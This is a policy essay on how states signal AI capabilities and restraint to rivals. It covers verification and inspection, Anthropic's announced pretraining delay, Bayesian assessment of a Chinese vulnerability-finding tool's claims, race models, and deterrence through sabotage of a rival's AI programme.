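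Escrow is a large reducible cost. A third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it attacks. Money is a poor choice because an aggressive government could wait until it got the money back and then attack. AI chips work better. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely as long as it didn't attack. An attacker strong enough to crush its rival might also be able to seize the chips, but it would have to do both at once, before the host country could destroy them.

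Patell and Guest consider these ideas speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to them today. The inequality also applies to escrow, so the chips would have to be worth as much as the advantage the United States was giving up.

### Why the rival's doubts help

The problem is easier if the rival isn't sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to attack. Patell and Guest argue that this is the realistic case. The United States then only needs to keep the risk below the level at which the rival would attack, rather than remove all fear.

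They give no figures, but the earlier example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 70% chance that it would then attack. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28%, above the 20% that the rival will tolerate. Lowering the rival's estimate of the chance of attack to 50% would bring the overall risk down to 20%. If the rival were certain that a decisive advantage was possible, the United States would have to lower that estimate to 25%.

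A convincing demonstration of strength moves the rival toward that certainty. A state that plans to show both strength and restraint should put its restraints in place before the demonstration, because the rival will be much harder to reassure afterwards.

The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the restraint only has to last until then. This makes temporary measures more useful than they first appear.

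### Inspections that reassure and expose

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit, and each visit would also be a chance to spy. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

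*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this case to introduce Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the access that reveals cheating can also reveal weak points and secrets that the inspecting state could use in a war. There may be no level of access that is enough to detect cheating without exposing too much.

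How much an inspection exposes depends on the technology. A missile silo is large, fixed and visible from space. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside and may learn commercial secrets. AI data centres fall in between. They are easy to find, but one building may serve customers, scientists and spies. An inspector who checks whether a company has trained a forbidden model may also learn which buildings do secret work, where the bottlenecks are and how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis. In a war, a rival could use that information to choose targets.

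Daley accepts that better technology can let inspectors learn more while intruding less, but argues that the same AI analysis makes spying easier. An analyst could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. The inspecting state can also store the reports and reanalyze them with future AI, so the other side has to guard against methods that don't exist yet.

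Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying makes a state share less, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. This is plausible, but Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed because analysis improved, and he doesn't estimate how strong the effect would be.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors would have to design their monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. A device in a data centre might report only whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size. Before anyone relied on such a device, experts would test how much its reports revealed over many months and in combination with other data. He admits that nobody knows whether this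 would work against a determined government, and that it can't limit what spies learn elsewhere.

He also wants joint tests of how easily a state could cheat, using methods that both sides accept in advance. During the test-ban debate, experts knew that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would produce a weaker signal. Opponents of the ban stressed this, although digging such a cavity in secret would have been difficult. Agreed estimates would make such risks harder to exaggerate. However, scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring for the later nuclear test ban, and AI changes too quickly for that.

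Daley has in mind an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which would give warning without limiting anyone. It would suit only states that expect to stay fairly close in AI capabilities. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign, even though its rivals would most like to see restraint from that country.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

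On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the key paragraph, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and denied that any incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

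Amodei presented this as a higher safety standard, not a message to a foreign government. A rival government could still read it as a message, so it is a useful test of the theory.

The six-week delay is mostly a sunk cost, because Anthropic can't get the time back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay doesn't distinguish restrained developers from aggressive ones, because an aggressive developer would also want to protect its weights from thieves and make its models obey. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although the essay contained other news.

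The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. This is closer to an installment cost, since the wait recurs with each model. It also ties the company's hands slightly because employees would notice a breach, though Anthropic put nothing in escrow.

The delay gives a worried rival very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks of AI very small, according to Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the wait, and its competitors can keep training. Even though the wait repeats, the total delay is short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay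 superintelligence by 37 days.

Anthropic could lose customers to a competitor that kept going, even if its delay had little effect on the field. But a foreign government is mainly worried about the United States, which gave up almost nothing.

If Beijing believed the announcement, it would expect Anthropic's next model to come later than planned. It would also learn that the company had judged its own security too weak for that model, which a spy might take as a reason to hurry. Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models would add little to what Beijing already knew. None of this is evidence about what the American government would do with a powerful model. The essay also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which a Chinese official could reasonably take as a promise to keep racing.

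Beijing also has no good way to check that the delay happened. When Anthropic earlier proposed a way to slow or pause AI worldwide, it said that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an earlier pause proposal as conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification. One company acting alone will not much impress a reader who expects those conditions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized an earlier slowdown on similar grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing.

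Lifland and his colleagues would go much further. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate a slowdown. That would require a far greater sacrifice, made by the whole country. Even a smaller delay would be more convincing if the company announced it in advance and let inspectors whom Beijing trusted confirm that the chips were not training the model. Washington would also have to stop other American companies from using the delay to get ahead.

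## Judging a rival's reveal

Officials in Beijing had little evidence beyond Anthropic's word that it had delayed its next model. A government watching a rival's reveal usually has more evidence, but it still has to decide how much to believe, and believing too little can do as much harm as believing too much.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that states have about each other into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a press release, gets its meaning from a shared understanding, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest state. An index is something the observer believes is tied to the capability or intention itself, which makes it hard to fake. A company's claim that its model can break a signature scheme is a signal, while a forged signature on a message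 the rival chose is an index.

An index is evidence only of what it is tied to, so the forged signature doesn't show that an AI model found the method. Jervis also warned that a state that knows which indices its rival trusts will try to manipulate them. Developers can manipulate benchmarks by training for them, so a test that was a good index when new may, two years later, be little better evidence than a press release.

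### How far to change one's mind

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has some capability. The rival then stages a display that a capable state would stage 80% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. Of 100 such rivals, 16 of the 20 capable ones would stage the display, and so would 8 of the 80 incapable ones. Since 16 of those 24 displays would come from capable rivals, the government should raise its estimate to 67%.

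If an incapable state could fake the display 40% of the time, 32 of the 48 displays would be fake and 16 real, so the estimate should rise only to 33%. The display might look the same in both cases. Analysts should therefore give more weight to how often a rival without the capability could have produced the same display than to how impressive it was.

Silence can be judged the same way, but its meaning depends on how secretive a capable rival would be. The table keeps the starting belief at 20% and the chance of a fake at 10%.

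| How often a capable rival would make the display | Belief after a display | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 5% |
| 30% | 43% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% | 21% |

In the last row, capable rivals are so secretive that a display is more likely to come from a bluffer, so it should lower the government's estimate.

A second display counts fully only if it is independent of the first. An independent display that is equally hard to fake would raise the estimate from 67% to 94%, but ten news reports about the first display would leave it at 67%.

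People don't naturally reason like this. Quek tested both sides of the exchange in an earlier experiment, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016). As the theory predicts, senders were more willing to pay for a signal when they meant to follow through, but receivers did not take payment as a sign that they would. A sender may therefore think it has made itself clear when the receiver has hardly noticed. Before a display, analysts can write down what they would expect to see from a capable rival and from an incapable one, so that they are less likely to treat whatever they see as confirmation of what they already thought.

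### What gave staged demonstrations away

Companies have often made AI systems look better on video than they were. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with someone in real time about drawings and hand gestures. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, and its blog post showed that staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. Gemini seems in the video to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors by watching a moving hand, but in the blog post it got pictures of all three gestures and a hint that it was a game.

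In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a gloved hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then said the robot could not yet do this autonomously.

Two months later the company Cognition showed its programming agent, Devin, apparently completing a paid freelance job. The programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the job advertisement and found that the customer had wanted instructions for running an existing model on a rented Amazon server, but Devin had done something else. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Timestamps on the screen showed that work that looked quick in the video had taken hours.

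None of these systems was a complete fake. The videos exaggerated how fast the systems were, how much they did alone or how closely they had followed the task, and outsiders could tell because the companies had left visible evidence. A government that edits its video more carefully may leave none. An analyst should therefore give a video little weight unless it shows the full inputs, a continuous clock and the original task, even if nothing in it looks wrong.

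### What 360 showed

In June 2026 Zhou, the founder of the Chinese firm 360, said that its Tulongfeng system equalled Mythos at finding software flaws and surpassed it in some respects (CBINEWS, *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos*, 2026). He described a group of AI agents that divide up the work, build isolated test environments and write exploit code to confirm each flaw. He also mentioned three flaws in Microsoft software that had gone unnoticed for five, eight and ten years, and said Microsoft had acknowledged all of them.

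Zhou's speech included some checkable examples, but he had a commercial interest in the subject. He warned that Chinese networks faced "one-way transparency" if only Americans had such tools, and his company, 360, sells protection against that danger. His admission that Chinese models lagged behind is easier to believe because it doesn't make his industry look good. But it also helped him promote 360's use of agents. AsiaOne reports that he claimed no other company had successfully deployed them.

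### Who checked the claim

Reuters could not verify the figures. Chinese authorities, who are not neutral, had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws, about 3%. In a Forbes report summarised in Antipov's *Qihoo 360* (2026), Dakota Cary of Georgetown University points to 360's role in a national database of software flaws run by China's Ministry of State Security. Cary had earlier found that 360 supplied the database with at least 35 flaws a year. In September the same database named 360 an outstanding technical support unit for AI security, according to 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026). The 105 confirmed flaws are probably real, because officials who want to use or repair them have no reason to accept imaginary ones. But those officials also have little reason to publicly contradict a partner about the rest.

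Microsoft is a better check, because it gains nothing by exaggerating what a Chinese company can do. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32845 · Microsoft · 365 Apps For Enterprise+1* (2026) credits Guang Gong and two others with finding the Office flaw that 360 says went undetected for eight years. The flaw is therefore real, and 360's people probably found it, since Gong is a well-known hacker who has published earlier discoveries as a 360 researcher.

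The listing doesn't show that AI did the work. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, 360 says its agent identified the flaw within minutes. But 360 has excellent human researchers. It won the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, and said its AI contributed to only about half of the flaws it identified there. 360 also says it found a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Two teams may have found it separately, but the discrepancy is a reason to check 360's other examples.

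Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich analysed 360's claims in April, before the Tulongfeng launch. He judged 360's AI capabilities significant but thought they did not yet match the reasoning described for Mythos. He found them closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work.

360 did not immediately respond to a request for comment in April, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026). It also did not comment to Forbes before the magazine's June report. Companies ignore reporters for many reasons, so this is very weak evidence.

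### What has appeared since

By late October, 360 was claiming more than 15,000 flaws, but it gave no updated number of official confirmations. Tulongfeng had also become the first product to pass an evaluation of flaw-finding agents by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) says the system met all 12 requirements, covering the variety of targets, the complexity of tasks, automation and accuracy. This is some evidence that the product works, but the article gives no scores and no comparison with Mythos, so a much weaker system might have passed too.

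The most striking result is 360's score of 99.4% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 real flaws. The headline of 中金在线's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026) calls this a success rate in discovering flaws, but the article says the flaws were reproduced. *CyberGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that the test mainly gives an agent a program's code and a written description of a known flaw, and asks for an input that triggers it. An agent hunting for unknown flaws has no description to start from. 360 also builds data on known flaws into its system, which could include some of the flaws in the test. The article mentions three rounds of independent evaluation, which may just mean three separate runs, and doesn't say who carried them out.

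High scores on this test have also become common. Mythos scored 83.1% in April, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. A university team reached 91.2% by August, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). If the test measured what Zhou was claiming, that team would have overtaken Mythos within four months.

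A result from Tencent, a competitor, makes Zhou's approach more plausible. Tencent (2026) ran the Chinese model GLM-5.1 inside its own system of security agents and solved 84.0% of the CyberGym tasks. The model's developer had reported 68.7% with Claude Code, a general programming tool. This suggests that good agents can make up for a weaker model on this test, but it doesn't show how well 360 has done this.

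In November, *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (徐, 2026) reported that the World Internet Conference had chosen Tulongfeng as a model case. The report cites the same evaluation and CyberGym score, so it adds almost no independent evidence. Its most useful new claim for an American analyst is that Tulongfeng has found flaws in OpenAI's Codex and in Claude Code. OpenAI and Anthropic know what 360 has reported to them and could say whether the flaws were real.

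The evidence for Mythos was much stronger at a similar stage. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the model's findings and that developers had patched 97. Mozilla and the British government's testers had also vouched for Mythos. No tester outside China appears to have run Tulongfeng.

### Putting numbers on the claim

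Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Tulongfeng is as good as Mythos Preview at finding new flaws. The percentages below are rough guesses, and the calculation treats the four pieces of evidence as independent.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's announcement | 80% | 50% | 29% |
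| 99.4% on CyberGym | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Pass from the state institute | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| No known foreign test by December | 60% | 85% | 40% |

The result depends most on the CyberGym row. If a system weaker than Mythos would score that well half the time, the final figure falls to 29%. Either way, the claim is plausible but more likely false than true. A narrower claim, that 360 has a useful AI tool for finding flaws, is very probably true.

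The date matters too. Open-weight models are six or seven months behind on cyber tests, so a Chinese system could match April's Mythos by the end of 2026 even if Zhou was exaggerating in June.

The right response to a 40% belief depends on the decision. If being caught unprepared would cost a power grid's operator ten times as much as preparing for such a tool, the operator should prepare at any belief above 10%. A government deciding whether to make a concession should want much better evidence. Emilio Iasiello of OODA Loop argues that the announcement matters even if nobody can verify the numbers, because Beijing appears to be treating automated flaw-finding as a national capability. That is a reasonable reading of China's aims, but it isn't evidence of Tulongfeng's capabilities.

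### Assuming the rival has nothing better

An analyst who catches a rival exaggerating may then assume that the rival has nothing else. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good private systems, and it would be "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume they had the best.

American companies keep their best models private for months, as OpenAI did with the model behind its 722 mathematics manuscripts. A government that knows about its own side's private models can easily overestimate its lead by comparing them with the rival's public ones. Suppose each side keeps its best model private for six months, and the rival's public models are seven months behind the government's side's public models. The true gap is seven months, but this comparison makes it look like 13.

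A lack of public discoveries is especially weak evidence in China, because the law requires companies to report software flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. Cary worries that the authorities delay publishing some flaws so that spies can use them first. The flaws 360 has named may therefore be the ones the state was willing to make public.

This doesn't justify assuming that a hidden system exists, because analysts would then treat any lack of evidence as confirmation. They can look for things that are hard to hide, such as chip purchases, electricity use and where leading researchers have gone to work. They can also give a range instead of an average. The ChinaTalk contributors' guesses about a secret Chinese Mythos were so far apart that averaging them would hide how little anyone knows.

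### A checklist for the receiver

- Write down the exact claim and its date. Finding new flaws and reproducing known ones are different abilities.
- Separate what the display proves from what the sender says about it, especially about how much the AI did alone.
- Estimate how often a rival without the capability could have produced the same display.
- Ask for the inputs, the failed attempts and an unbroken record of the time taken.
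- Find out who checked the claim, who paid them and whether they could safely have said no.
- Count reports that rely on the same test as one piece of evidence.
- Ask companies on your own side what they already know, such as whether the rival has reported real flaws to them.
- Estimate separately what the rival may be hiding, and compare its public systems only with your own public ones.

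## When a reveal speeds up the rival instead of deterring it

If a government believes a rival's display, it may back down, as the rival hopes. It may also spend more, cut corners to catch up, or attack the programme behind the display. Models of technology races help explain when learning about a rival makes a race more dangerous.

### What the race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build a powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety, and the team with the best performance wins. In this model, the race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities, if each would hate to see another win.

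Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise this in a model of two states. Each has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety lowers performance, k, so k = x − s. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is the enmity between the two.

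Suppose that the better performer always wins, that η is 0.9, and that one state's capability is 0.45 higher than the other's. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard expects a payoff of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from losing, so it will cut its own safety to as low as 0.05 to win. That would only bring it level, but if the leader were any safer than 0.5, the laggard could overtake it. The leader therefore stays at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of only 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With a lead of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

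If each state knows only its own capability, it can't react to a close race. A strong state takes more care because it will probably win anyway, and most of the danger comes from races in which both states are weak. When capabilities vary widely, two states are close in capability more often than they are both weak, so openness can make things worse.

Real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the weaker performer some chance of winning:

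Pr(A wins) = e^(m × k_A) / (e^(m × k_A) + e^(m × k_B))

Here m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A side with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if m is 2 and 88% if m is 10.

How much a state gains by cutting safety depends on decisiveness (m). If two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, but to 73% when m is 10. For a state that is 0.6 behind, the same cut raises its chance from 0.2% to only 0.7% when m is 10. Learning that a race is close therefore tempts both sides to drop their safety work. They have less reason to compete if they learn that one side is far ahead.

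Which effect is larger depends on m. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and riskier when m is above that. At that threshold, a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. The risk also grows if the eventual loser runs dangerous tests of its own, because each state then leaves some of the safety work to the other.

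Nobody can measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and researchers are confident about what they need to build it. That describes much of current AI development. But followers have been catching up within months, so losing one round has done them little harm. Leaders will cut corners if they believe the next round is final, whether or not it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such talk makes a demonstration more likely to start a dangerous race.

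### An experiment with a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced each other for money. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

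Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no safer than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of how much risk players liked to take didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. When players were level, this nearly doubled the odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%. The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

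The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hit everyone. And every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have led to safer play. But if the main pattern holds for governments, a sender should worry about how careful it looks as well as how strong. A state that shows a powerful model together with its safety tests would give its rival less reason to skip safety tests.

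### Bombers, Sputnik and missiles

At air displays near Moscow in the summer of 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again, so American observers counted many more than there were. American intelligence soon forecast a large Soviet lead in long-range bombers, known as the bomber gap. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

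The Soviet display, which was meant to make the country look strong, probably helped to cause that increase, but the American bomber programme was already well under way. The B-52 first flew in 1952 and was entering service around the time of the displays. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

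On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until then. The United States launched its own satellite four months later, and within a year it had set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA.

The United States could launch a satellite four months after Sputnik only because most of the work was already done. Washington had announced its satellite plans in 1955, and the Army used a version of a rocket that had first flown in 1956. So Sputnik got the Army permission to launch and brought far more money to science and space research, but it didn't create the American programme.

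The American belief in a missile gap came from a Soviet bluff. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States had about 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

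Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American build-up might not have happened if Khrushchev had backed up his claims, because a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to race. But he had almost nothing to show. His bluff also explains only part of the build-up. Eisenhower had made these missiles a top priority in 1955, two years before the boast, and the United States added more than 960 of its 1,000 missiles after it knew it was ahead. The bluff probably sped up the early work and made a large force easier to defend in Congress.

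As a contrast, Emery-Xu and colleagues point to South Africa, which secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. The case is a weak test of secrecy because none of South Africa's neighbours had a comparable programme to speed up.

### AlphaGo and DeepSeek R1

The two best-known AI shocks were not meant to deter anyone. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game with a huge following in China. In May 2017, it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the matches China's Sputnik moment.

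The second match came too late to have caused a national plan that appeared in July. The first may well have made officials more ambitious, but China already had an industrial strategy from 2015, a three-year AI plan from May 2016 and companies such as Baidu with large AI laboratories. The matches probably did more to make the plan urgent and prestigious than to bring it about. Chinese engineers also learned from DeepMind's published description of its method. Tencent's Go program won a computer tournament in Japan a year after the first match.

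In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap R1 model seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring forward some releases.

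That promise is the clearest sign of acceleration, although companies often release products early to answer a competitor. The larger American effort had already begun. In 2024 a congressional commission had called for an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion plan for data centres six days before Nvidia's shares fell. R1 suggested that the race was close, which made it harder to argue that the United States could safely slow down.

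### China's response to Mythos

Chinese technology media largely believed Anthropic when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried most about being left out, because American companies could use the model to repair their systems while Chinese companies would have to find and fix the same flaws themselves. This was somewhat overstated, since anyone can install a patch for open-source software, but Chinese companies would have to wait for it. Anthropic refused to give Beijing access, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*.

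Several signs suggest that the announcement encouraged China to move faster. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) calls the restricted release an exclusive club and says it makes independent Chinese technology more urgent. Li works at a research institute with links to the Chinese state. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials feared Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon and resented having no access even for ordinary use.

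It is much harder to find something China did that it would not have done without the reveal. Beijing has been trying to replace foreign technology for over a decade, and American limits on chip sales gave it a strong reason to do so before Mythos existed. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) links China's faster push for self-sufficiency to its reduced urgency about getting those limits lifted. The security company 360 was already using AI to look for flaws in April, so Mythos may have changed how 360 advertised its product more than the product itself. Chinese officials were also drafting sanctions on American AI companies, but they planned to use them if Washington acted first in a dispute over copied models.

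China Books Review's *Before parity* says that Chinese intelligence is "undoubtedly" directing its full force against Mythos. This is likely, but the essay gives no evidence of a particular operation. To reduce the resentment, it suggests that Anthropic's engineers could run Mythos, up to a usage cap, on the code of a few important Chinese companies in return for Chinese restraint. But the companies would have to show their code, and its flaws, to an American company.

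There is better evidence that Mythos helped to restart talks. The US and China had held only one official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes the Trump administration as unenthusiastic about another. On April 24, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for the May summit. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials said that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted discussions about an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Trump administration's attitude had changed within weeks.

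The governments agreed in May to resume their dialogue, and in September they agreed on the incident channel.

Mythos was not the only reason. Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts had continued throughout, and the two presidents were going to meet anyway. Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026) reports that the May summit was mainly about trade. But the officials' accounts and the timing make it likely that Mythos moved AI safety up the American agenda. There is less evidence about what persuaded Beijing.

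In the race models, learning that a rival is close makes both sides less careful. Geopolitechs explains why this knowledge could instead lead Washington to talk to Beijing. If American companies have to test their models before release and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will catch up sooner. And if Washington restricts access to its most dangerous models, criminals and terrorists could still get equivalent ones from China. Both problems are worse when China is only months behind.

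The same reasoning makes some Chinese observers suspect that the United States proposes limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Some Chinese experts also worry that joint tests would be a cover for spying.

Talks have not ended the competition. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American limits on AI chips were already testing relations in November. So far, Mythos seems to have given both governments more reason to race as well as to talk.

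### Attacking the rival's programme

A state that can't catch up may try to stop its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this threat as a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They think superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, so they expect rivals to watch each other's projects and sabotage any that gets too close, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with missiles. The threat of sabotage would then keep each state from rushing to build superintelligence. The paper recommends that the two sides support this arrangement with better communication and verification, and build data centres away from cities.

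Each state then has to know when its rival is getting close. AI Frontiers gives four reasons why this is difficult:

- The things that are easiest to watch, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's engineers credited much of R1's performance to better algorithms.
- A breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report it.
- Many laboratories at many sites may be doing the work.
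- Spies who are checking on a project can also steal from it, so each side has a reason to shut them out.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive system. Intelligence analysts would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival were close, and 10% of the time if it were not, perhaps because it was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. Out of 1,000 cases, 40 alarms would be real and 95 would be false, so an alarm would mean only about a 30% chance of danger. But the state in the earlier example, which would lose 20 by fighting and 100 by being crushed later, attacks at any risk above 20%, so it would attack even though the alarm was probably false.

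A reveal could prevent that attack. Suppose the accused state admits inspectors who would clear 90% of harmless projects but only 20% of dangerous ones. A clean report would lower the estimated chance that the project is dangerous from 30% to about 9%. Without such a report, each side may decide that the other is about to attack and that it should attack first.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would currently attack the other's AI programme. Both have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme, and many politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction. In the example, if the risk of nuclear war raised the harm from attacking from 20 to 80, the state would attack only if it was more than 80% sure of the danger.

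They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at a growing rate. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as President Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba. This is a good reason not to use self-improvement as a display of strength. They also think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American display meant to deter it could instead alarm it into racing.

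### Warning signs that a reveal will provoke

A planner can look for most of these before the reveal. The last two appear only afterwards.

- The rival's leaders describe AI as a race with a finish line, and think they are only slightly behind.
- The rival has a programme that lacks only money or permission, as the American Army did before Sputnik.
- Powerful groups in the rival's country would gain from alarm. An air force, a security company or an opposition politician may exaggerate the display for its own purposes.
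- The reveal tells the rival about a danger but denies it the means of defence. Complaints about exclusion are a sign of this, and the sender can sometimes answer them with patches or supervised testing.
- The sender has recently skipped safety tests or dropped a promise to slow down, so the rival can say that it is only doing the same.
- The display shows how fast the sender is improving, especially if AI is doing the research.
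- The rival has no reliable way to check how far the programme has got, and no one to call if it sees something alarming.
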